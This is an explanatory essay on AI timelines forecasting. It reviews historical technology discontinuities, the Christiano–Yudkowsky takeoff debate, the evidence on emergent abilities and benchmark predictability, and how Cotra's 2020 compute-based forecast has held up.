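Because some algorithmic gains grow with scale, algorithmic progress also depends partly on compute growth, yet forecasters usually extrapolate the two trends separately. If a shortage of chips or money stopped training runs from growing, the part of algorithmic progress that comes from scaling up old ideas would stop too. A forecaster who slowed only the compute trend would then expect TAI too early.

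A multiplier can't describe a method that makes more compute usable, because the old method doesn't work at the larger scale and so there is no compute figure to compare. Patel and Han think making more compute usable was the main contribution of model research, since larger networks and longer training runs tend to break without new designs. This problem affects a forecast least if new designs keep arriving in time to continue the trend, as Xu suggested they do.

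A multiplier on compute also cannot substitute for a skill that AI lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that better algorithms can enable qualitatively new capabilities as well as save compute. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, efficiency gains let a fixed stock of chips do more work on the tasks that AI can already do, but people still have to do the others. Under his central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, if AI can do half of the research tasks, even unlimited compute raises research output only about sixfold. Larger gains require methods that let AI do more of the tasks.

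It can also be hard to tell early on which kind a new method is. In the small-scale comparison, all the differences between a 2017 LSTM and a modern Transformer were together worth 7.9 times the compute, which is useful but not revolutionary. The much larger advantage appears only in bigger training runs, so forecasters can't measure it until someone has done those runs.

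## How often do technologies jump off their trends, and should AI?

Even if forecasters can't tell in advance how large a new method's advantage will be, they can ask how often past technologies left their trends. AI Impacts studied this question between 2015 and 2020. Its researchers wanted a starting probability for a jump in AI, because people who expected one and people who didn't were both relying on history.

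AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps from friends, social media, a bounty on its website and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. For each one, the researchers looked for a measure with historical data, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day. Many suggestions dropped out because they could not find the data, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. That left 37 trends, or 38 in the project's own tally.

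For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or exponential curve and counted how many years early the record had come. They switched to a faster trend only after two surprising records in a row, so that a single jump couldn't redefine the trend.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

Grace reported ten clear breaks from established trends that were each worth more than a hundred years of earlier progress, and five more that were each worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier data were so sparse or erratic that she didn't find this remarkable. The sizes below come mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the researchers kept updating until 2020.

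| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
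| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these were not very useful. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

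Several famous inventions caused little or no jump in the trends. Penicillin caused no jump in any measure of syphilis that the researchers checked. The printing press mostly changed the rate of progress, cutting the doubling time of book production from 104 years to 43.

Grace noticed that jumps were most common in product features that were not the product's main point, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the unclear ones, and the other 22 averaged 0.7.

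### Nuclear weapons, by weight and by price

Nuclear weapons show how much the result depends on the measure. Weight for weight, explosives had improved only about fourfold in the thousand years before 1945, and the first nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times better than the best of them. If explosives had kept quadrupling every thousand years, that improvement would have taken

1,000 × log(2,250) / log(4) ≈ 5,600 years

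With more exact dates and figures, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates a jump of about 7,000 years of progress. The jump is still more than 3,000 years with a straight-line trend or with an exponential trend that leaves out early gunpowder.

The price of an explosion did not jump in this way. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton, and a nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make. Including the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, the nine bombs that existed by 1946 cost about $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price covers only the explosive, while the nuclear figures cover much more of the weapon. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on an AI discussion forum, compares cost per death and finds that nuclear bombs cost about as much as firebombing during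 the war and about a tenth as much by 1950.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress tends to be gradual on the measures people care about most, because people search hardest for improvements there and can usually find plenty of small ones. Armies cared about explosive power per kilogram, but they cared more about what it cost. This explanation also fits Grace's finding about product features. But the price data cover too few years for AI Impacts to test whether price jumped, so the nuclear case is only mild support.

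### From a list of jumps to a rate

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one clear jump worth more than a century of progress. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had previously thought.

These rates are too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts calls them a loose upper bound. The researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they followed some trends for only part of their history. That would make the rates too low, but it is a minor problem.

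The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, whose editors weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the list). Guessing that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he estimated that a technology has roughly a 10% chance of ever having a large, clear jump. For technologies that do have one, he estimated a chance of about 1% a year.

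Sempere's sample is better than that of AI Impacts, but his measurements are worse. He relied mostly on encyclopedia entries and his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. A researcher on the AI Impacts project pointed out that the two studies shared eight technologies. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausible big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three. The researcher also noted that Sempere's list mixes broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms, and that a broad field has many more chances to produce a jump.

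The size of the jump matters too. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so a hundredfold gain equals only about three years of progress, and a hundred-year jump would be a gain of about 10⁷⁰. A forecaster who applies the rate of hundred-year jumps in other technologies is using the rate of something that can't happen on the compute trend.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a ten-year jump. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier image-recognition programs, though the trend before it covered just two years. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and the most noticeable departure was a program about four years ahead of the trend.

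### Christiano's case for smooth progress

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argues that we should generally expect few jumps in valuable technology, because it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself. If many people want the thing, and the slightly worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build the worse version first. The same reasoning applies to that version, and so on back to existing products. The first very powerful AI should therefore replace something only a little less powerful.

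He therefore predicts that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. So AI should be obviously transforming the world for a few years before it does so at full speed. Cotra relied on a similar expectation of continuity when she gave the lifetime anchor a low weight.

This argument relies heavily on competition for money. Suppose a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano thinks it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for another company to raise half as much six months earlier and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, since that company would earn enormous profits for those six months. The argument is weaker where few people are trying to build a technology or nobody can sell a worse version of it.

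Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to gradual progress. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives with similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build nuclear plants, so this ability could change suddenly while the traits under selection changed slowly. AI developers, by contrast, will try to make their systems useful at every step.

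### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and then argued about it with Christiano online. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), they agree that powerful AI will have precursors but disagree about whether the precursors will have nearly as much effect as the powerful AI itself.

Yudkowsky's main example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. An hour before the pile started a self-sustaining reaction, it was almost able to. But a chain reaction depends on how many neutrons each neutron produces, and small differences in that number compound. If each generation has 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, almost none are left after 10,000 generations. At 1.001 times, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points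 out that this analogy is about how quickly a single pile goes from inert to reactive, and is unrelated to the jump in the power of bombs.

His other examples follow the same pattern. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding them. Whatever evolution was selecting for, humans show that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can produce a mind that works in vastly more areas. Yudkowsky thinks this is evidence about what kinds of mind are possible, and that Christiano's reply only explains it away.

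Two of his arguments concern money. The first is that regulation may stop nearly-as-good AI from earning much. He notes that designing a vaccine takes a day but getting permission to sell it takes far longer, so halving the design time is worth almost nothing. The second is that investors often miss the right idea. AI may attract a great deal of money while little of it goes to the approach that leads to AGI, just as the Wright brothers worked with a tiny fraction of what the world spent on machines for travel.

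These examples show that a small technical difference can have a large effect. They don't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky picked them for being striking. The Flyer is also a mixed example. By Grace's figures, it flew at about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of record-holding ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a substantial jump. The huge jump came only in 1919, once aeroplanes had the range to cross.

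Christiano's best reply starts from his expectation that AI systems will contribute more and more to AI research until they match the output of human researchers. At that point they are, by definition, improving AI at about the pace people do, so the next doubling of progress should take about a year rather than ten seconds. Later doublings might take six months, then three. If the times kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into one more year, so Christiano's smooth progress could still be extremely fast. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research well enough to say when AI systems had matched human researchers.

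Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit whenever an AI system surprised people but rarely said beforehand what he expected. They looked for something to bet on during the conversation but didn't settle on anything, though they later made a bet about mathematics.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Yudkowsky and Christiano kept returning to AlphaGo. In October 2015 it beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and it won 99.8% of its games against other programs. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that this was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. In 2021 he added that AlphaGo had broken the trend with only a small amount of new technology. Christiano thought the jump was "more like a few years" and attributed it to DeepMind assigning a large team to a problem on which an individual programmer had set the previous record.

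DeepMind also used far more hardware. The Go programs in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* ran on anything from two-core laptops to the 1,202 processors AlphaGo used against Fan Hui. In the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage could find no earlier program that used more than about 36. DeepMind also tested smaller versions of AlphaGo, the smallest of which had 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor (GPU), and published a rating for each:

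- on the full system, with 176 GPUs, AlphaGo was about 1,200 Elo points ahead of Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs
- on one machine with eight GPUs, it was about 960 points ahead
- on one machine with a single GPU, it was about 250 points ahead

About four fifths of the 1,200-point lead disappears on hardware close to what its rivals used. If the full lead were worth a decade of progress, the remaining 250 points would be worth about two years, close to Christiano's estimate.

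But hardware didn't produce the lead by itself. Crazy Stone didn't use GPUs, so adding 176 of them would not have helped it. Facebook's program ran on as many as 64, yet no program before AlphaGo had beaten a professional on equal terms. AlphaGo gained so much from the extra hardware because its neural networks could use it. As with the old chess engine Rebel, the gap between the old method and the new one widened with more compute. AlphaGo was a moderate step at the compute its rivals used, but a jump at the compute DeepMind could afford.

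This supports Christiano's explanation of the jump, since he expects jumps when spending on a neglected problem suddenly rises. It is less reassuring about AGI, because his view requires developers to have already spent heavily on whatever approach reaches AGI first, and DeepMind was a rich company that noticed an approach others had neglected. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

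### What a base rate can do

A forecaster who starts from Sempere's 10% base rate needs fairly strong evidence about AI itself to reach 80%. A few vivid examples of jumps in other technologies are not enough, because the 10% already accounts for them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews the main reasons for thinking AGI is special and finds none compelling, though it leaves the question open. For example, AI that improves AI would be a feedback loop, but feedback loops are common and very few come to dominate the world. Intelligence might depend on one simple idea, but people have discovered many simple ideas without causing a jump.

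Sempere raised his own estimate for AI to 30%, with a 2% chance each year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He said he hadn't done this in a principled way, and gave OpenAI's GPT-3 as a possible reason. Another forum user objected that GPT-3 had followed a scaling law that its developers had already worked out. Taking Sempere's figures as they stand, the chance of a large jump within ten years is

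0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 5.5%

and within 25 years it is about 12%.

The calculation puts the probability of a jump at about 0.6% in the first year and slightly less in each year after that, whatever is happening in AI at the time, so it can't predict when a jump will happen. It also can't identify which ability would jump, and a jump in Go matters much less than a jump in the ability to do AI research. To say when a jump is likely, a forecaster needs to know that some ability has a threshold and how close current systems are to it.

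## Can steady growth in computing power produce a sudden gain in a skill?

Researchers have looked hardest for such thresholds in language models. Kaplan and colleagues fitted smooth curves to models' average error over every kind of text, so a particular skill, such as adding three-digit numbers, could still appear abruptly.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed dozens of skills that seemed to improve suddenly as computing power grew. They argued that nobody could have predicted these emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP.

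Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suspected the problem was that GPT-3 read only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and beat chance with about eight times as much training compute, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

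However, the compute threshold for a skill isn't fixed. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models, trained with more compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM's better training data and different design might explain this.

### When the test creates the jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% of the time. At 99% per token, it gets the whole answer right about 74% of the time. In the table, the rate of wrong tokens halves at every step:

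| Wrong tokens | Answers with all 30 tokens right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 2.5% | 47% |
| 1.25% | 69% |

A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. On 100 questions, a model that gets 20% of its tokens wrong will usually score zero, so it looks unable to do the task.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assume that the loss on each token falls as a power of the model's size. If it falls as a power of compute C, the score has the same form:

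score = exp(−L · a · C^(−k))

where L is the number of tokens in the answer, and a and k are constants. Raising the score from 10% to 90% takes 22^(1/k) times more compute, whatever the length of the answer. A longer answer delays the rise but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis.

The rise can therefore take years. With k at 0.5, going from 10% to 90% takes about 480 times more compute, or 3.8 years at the current fivefold annual growth. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve of this kind to language models' scores on school maths problems and reports exponents from about 0.12 to 0.38, depending on how many attempts a model got at each problem. Even at the top of that range, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 3,700 times more compute, or five years of growth. Better algorithms would shorten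 these times.

A rise this slow can still look like a jump if the chart shows few models. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested had only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest.

### What happened when they changed the measure

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact scoring, which gives credit only for fully correct answers, scores jumped as the models got larger when the answers had four or five digits. The paper then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct them, and the scores improved smoothly. It also added more test questions, which showed that even the smallest models beat chance under exact scoring.

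"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that many sudden gains come from the way a skill is scored. BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, uses 39 measures, but more than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under just two of them, exact matching and multiple-choice marks. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability a model puts on the right option. The paper also describes an experiment that created a jump on purpose. Small networks that reconstructed photographs improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain the skill suddenly when the experiment counted only the photographs whose error fell below a cutoff.

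Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But this didn't let them predict when the scores would start to rise.

### Two replies

One reply is that partial credit is sometimes worthless. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and most programs with one wrong line don't run. Someone who wants to use a model for such work will see a sudden gain, even if a researcher measuring edit distance sees a gradual one. Edit distance can show that a skill is on its way, while exact scoring shows when people can rely on it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best measure depends on what people want. They claim only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, not that such abilities are impossible. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists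 thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

Some jumps remain under smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. It scored them by ordinary accuracy and by two smooth measures, the probability the model gave to the right answer and the Brier score. All three improved abruptly once the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level.

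*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a different kind of abruptness. It trained many models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and scored each model by its highest loss on any single token. This measure has no pass/fail cutoff, yet the results fell into two separate clusters. If extra compute mainly raises the share of runs that end up in the better cluster, the average over many runs could improve smoothly even though each run either gains the skill or doesn't. A company that can afford only one very large run would then risk ending up with a model that lacks the skill.

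The most dramatic case is grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises late in training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of simple mathematical operations. A network would first memorise its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Long after that, its accuracy on new examples would rise to 100%. Each answer was a single symbol, so the arithmetic of the 30-token answer can't explain the jump.

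Grokking doesn't happen in all training, though. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced it to a mismatch between how training error and test error depend on the size of a network's weights. They could make networks grok on images, language and molecules, and remove grokking from the mathematical tasks where Power's team had found it. Grokking also happens within one network during training, whereas the charts of emergent abilities compare finished models of different sizes. Grokking shows that smooth training can produce a sudden skill, but not how often this happens when developers build larger language models.

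The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in smooth measures, in the loss on single examples and in networks' internal workings. The review leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. On this evidence, a forecaster should be suspicious of any jump in an all-or-nothing score, but can't rule out real jumps.

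### Predicting the average and predicting one task

For forecasting, whether a jump could have been predicted matters more than whether it is real. Researchers can test predictability by fitting a curve to the scores of small models and checking how well it predicts the score of a larger one.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried to predict how often a model with 6.9 billion parameters would make mistakes on 17 tasks, using only experiments that took at least 20 times less compute. They repeated the test with three collections of training text. The table shows how far off their predictions were, as a percentage of the actual error rate.

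| Task | Size of the miss |
|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.05% to 2.9% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 2% to 17% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 5% to 29% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 14% to 17% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 26% to 82% |

Predictions of the average have smaller errors than predictions for single tasks partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and about equally large, the error on their average would be about a quarter as large. But the predictions of the average were accurate only when the fit included a fairly large model. When Gadre and colleagues left out their 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error in one of these predictions grew from 0.05% to 10.6%. They had also chosen tasks on which a small model already beat chance by at least ten points, which excluded the kind of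 task on which Wei's team had found jumps. They report that adding harder tasks didn't overturn the result.

Scores on a single multiple-choice test are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 3%, and a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but the larger model still chooses the wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer with the wrong options, the correlation was strong for only about 40%, and scoring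 the answers as right or wrong weakened it further. The Brier score, which is a smooth measure, didn't restore the correlation, so a smooth measure can remove an apparent jump and still be hard to forecast.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) also found that performance on single tasks is hard to predict. It reanalysed existing data on how task scores relate to prediction error. The usual straight-line relationship fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the set-up could completely change the trend.

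### How far ahead the forecasts work

The 2025 study of maths problems by Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how far ahead compute can predict a score. They predicted the results of the largest model in Pythia, an openly released family, from those of models trained with less compute. The forecasts were reliable only if some of those models had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. The target model took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, roughly a 23,000th of Grok 4's total, so this range may not hold for today's largest models.

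In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and checking it against newer ones. Predicting the best scores directly from compute, as Owen did in 2024, gave a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The best method used the release date to predict a model's general ability across benchmarks, then used that ability to predict its score on each benchmark. Its typical error was about 8 points. The release date may work better because it also reflects better algorithms, which a count of FLOP misses. However, few models ever held the record, so the difference is uncertain. The compute figures also left out the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer.

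In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied thousands of openly released models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, then checked whether 98% of later models also fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of 98%.

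This result is weaker than it may sound. The two points describe how many models scored above the ceiling, not how accurately anyone predicted their scores. A ceiling that ignored compute did fairly well, missing by 3.6 points on average across the benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curve based on compute. The check also covered only later models whose compute was within the range of the earlier ones, so it shows that the relation between compute and scores stayed fairly stable over time, but not that a forecaster could extend it to larger models.

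Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters went from about 3% to about 94% on hard maths problems between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they went from about 15% to 52%. The later models may have had more training, but they were no larger. A forecaster who expected maths skill to require much larger models would have been badly wrong.

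### Looking for a skill before it appears

Forecasters may do better by looking for signs of the skill itself. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions by stronger models and checked how highly each model rated the next token at each step. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rate the right steps highly, so this measure can reveal progress while the model's score is still flat.

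Researchers combined such checks into several measures and followed models through their training. The measures predicted a model's later accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of forecasts based on compute or general prediction error. If compute grows fivefold a year, an 18-fold increase takes a little under two years. The method needs a test and good worked solutions to it, so it can't reveal a skill that nobody has thought to test. The experiment also followed models only within their own training runs, so it hasn't shown that the method can predict a skill in a new generation of models.

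### What a forecaster can date

Forecasters can predict average performance over many tasks better than the date of any one skill, even if every skill arrives suddenly. Suppose a benchmark tests 100 skills, and each appears abruptly once compute reaches some threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a thousandfold range. If compute grew fivefold a year, models would cross the range in 4.3 years and gain about 23 skills a year. The total would rise steadily, and a forecaster who knew only the range could predict it well, but she could not tell when in those 4.3 years any particular skill would appear.

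AI can also suddenly become able to do a job while its average score rises steadily. Suppose a job needs ten of the 100 skills, chosen at random, and models can't do it if they lack any of them. On average, models would gain the last of the ten after 3.9 years, when they had about 91 of the skills. To predict when this would happen, the forecaster would need to know which skills the job requires and how much compute the hardest of them takes, and she has the least evidence from today's models about the hardest skills.

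## How well did the 2020 forecast and its critics' predictions hold up?

Nobody can score the date in Cotra's 2020 forecast yet, because TAI hasn't arrived and 2050 is 24 years away. Her assumptions about budgets, prices and algorithms are easier to check, since there are now several years of data on each. In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander found that Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. He took his figures from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's measurements to correct a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's work at Open Philanthropy.

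### The four inputs

| Input | Cotra's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.4× a year | About $400 million for GPT-4.5; growth of about 2.5× a year |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ in 2020, then 1.3× a year | Nearly 10¹⁸ in 2020; growth of 1.35× to 1.6× a year |
| Length of training runs | No separate term | Growing, with a limit ahead |
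| Algorithmic progress | About 1.3× a year | About 3× a year |

Alexander credits Cotra with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. That is a little generous, because she forecast the cost of a single training run. In the comments under *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent $400 million on training GPT-4.5, compared with $7 billion on all its computing in 2024. The kind of cost Cotra forecast was therefore only about 6% of the company's computing bill.

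Cotra got the growth rate of FLOP per dollar nearly right, but her starting value was too low. In her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote that she should have multiplied her 2020 figure by 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. The simplified medium-horizon calculation uses a rate of 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, so that mistake alone makes the date about 2.3 years too late.

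Cotra's forecast budget for 2025 was too high and her FLOP per dollar too low, so the errors partly cancelled. At her original price, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. Reaching her figure from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ in five years requires growth of 4.2× a year, within the range of four to five that Crox takes from Epoch AI. But Cotra expected budgets to grow much more slowly after 2025, which would cut the growth of physical compute to about 1.9× a year. Epoch AI's trend line was still fivefold a year in November 2026.

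Alexander also lists the length of training runs as something Cotra left out. Running the same chips for twice as long doubles the FLOP. But Cotra's budget already allowed for this, because she forecast a developer's spending on the whole run, and a longer run costs more. Growth from longer runs will also run out. Epoch AI has estimated when runs might stop getting longer, given how fast chips and algorithms improve.

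The 2020 forecast made a large error on algorithmic progress. Cotra deliberately assumed slower gains than the 1.7× a year in OpenAI's study of image recognition. Christiano's summary of an older study of six fields estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every 13 to 36 months, and Cotra thought a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that many readers would want to change her rate, some of them toward faster progress.

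Those readers were right, but using the image study's rate unchanged would not have been enough. In the simplified calculation, 1.7× a year moves the medium-horizon crossing only from 2042 to about 2039, while 3× a year moves it to about 2032. Astral Codex Ten attributes the image study's low rate to its choice of task, since matching a 2012 image classifier is easy by today's standards and progress on harder tasks has been much faster. The 3× figure is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly 3× to 4× a year, and Epoch AI's 2026 guess for all of training is much higher.

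### How many years the errors cost

Alexander puts the actual growth of effective compute at 10.7× a year, made up of 3.6× from physical compute and 3.0× from algorithms. He then says that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6× a year in effective compute. The same number for two different quantities could be a coincidence, but Crox gives a lower figure for Davidson's model, and his notes list enough of its settings to check it. The share of the world economy spent on chips grows 19% a year, the share of those chips used for training grows 55%, and the economy grows 3%:

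physical compute: 1.19 × 1.55 × 1.03 ≈ 1.9

Inputs to software research grow 18% a year, and each doubling of them gives 1.25 doublings of software performance:

algorithms: 1.18^1.25 ≈ 1.23

Together that makes 2.3× a year. Population growth and slow improvements in hardware raise it to about 2.5×, the figure Crox gives. Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5×.

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. The time it takes to cover them is 12 / log₁₀(g), where g is the yearly growth in effective compute:

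| Growth a year | Where the figure comes from | Years needed | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Davidson's model, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6× | The old forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7× | Observed, according to Astral Codex Ten | 12 | 2032 |
| 12× | Observed, according to Crox | 11 | 2031 |

So the growth rates alone can explain a miss of ten to twenty years. By Alexander's figures, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between expected and observed growth, measured in orders of magnitude. By Crox's, it accounts for a little over half, and the rest is physical compute, which Davidson expected to double each year but which actually quadrupled.

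Alexander thinks that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. This is true in a simplified calculation that omits her caps on the total gain from algorithms, which range from two to five orders of magnitude. At 3× a year, algorithmic progress would reach a two-order cap in about four years and a five-order cap by 2030. With a five-order cap on the medium-horizon anchor, the crossing would come in about 2036. A three-order cap would delay it to about 2043, slightly later than her original rate gives without a cap. The caps, which were mostly guesswork, therefore matter about as much as the rate.

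The fast growth may not last for twelve years either. At 3.6× a year in physical compute, the largest training run would use about 10³⁰ FLOP by 2032. Crox expects energy to become a serious constraint at around 10²⁹ FLOP, and money at about the same time, since by 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models. He therefore slows the trends in his own forecast.

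### Davidson's model and the date of 2030

Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the compute requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research, as he describes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Cotra's trends depend only on the date, but in Davidson's model progress in chips and software depends on how much money, labour and compute go into research, and AI supplies more of the labour as it improves. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he states that AGI comes from improving and scaling up current methods, so the model doesn't cover new paradigms.

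The model works in steps:

1. Effective compute grows with spending and research.
2. As it grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks that people did in 2020, weighted by what people earned for doing them.
3. Once AI can do about 6% of all tasks, and about 20% of those in AI research, investors notice and spending rises faster.
4. AI does more of the research, which speeds up the growth in step 1.

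Davidson's central guess is that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. At the observed growth rate of 12× a year, those last four would take about 3.7 years even without any help from AI.

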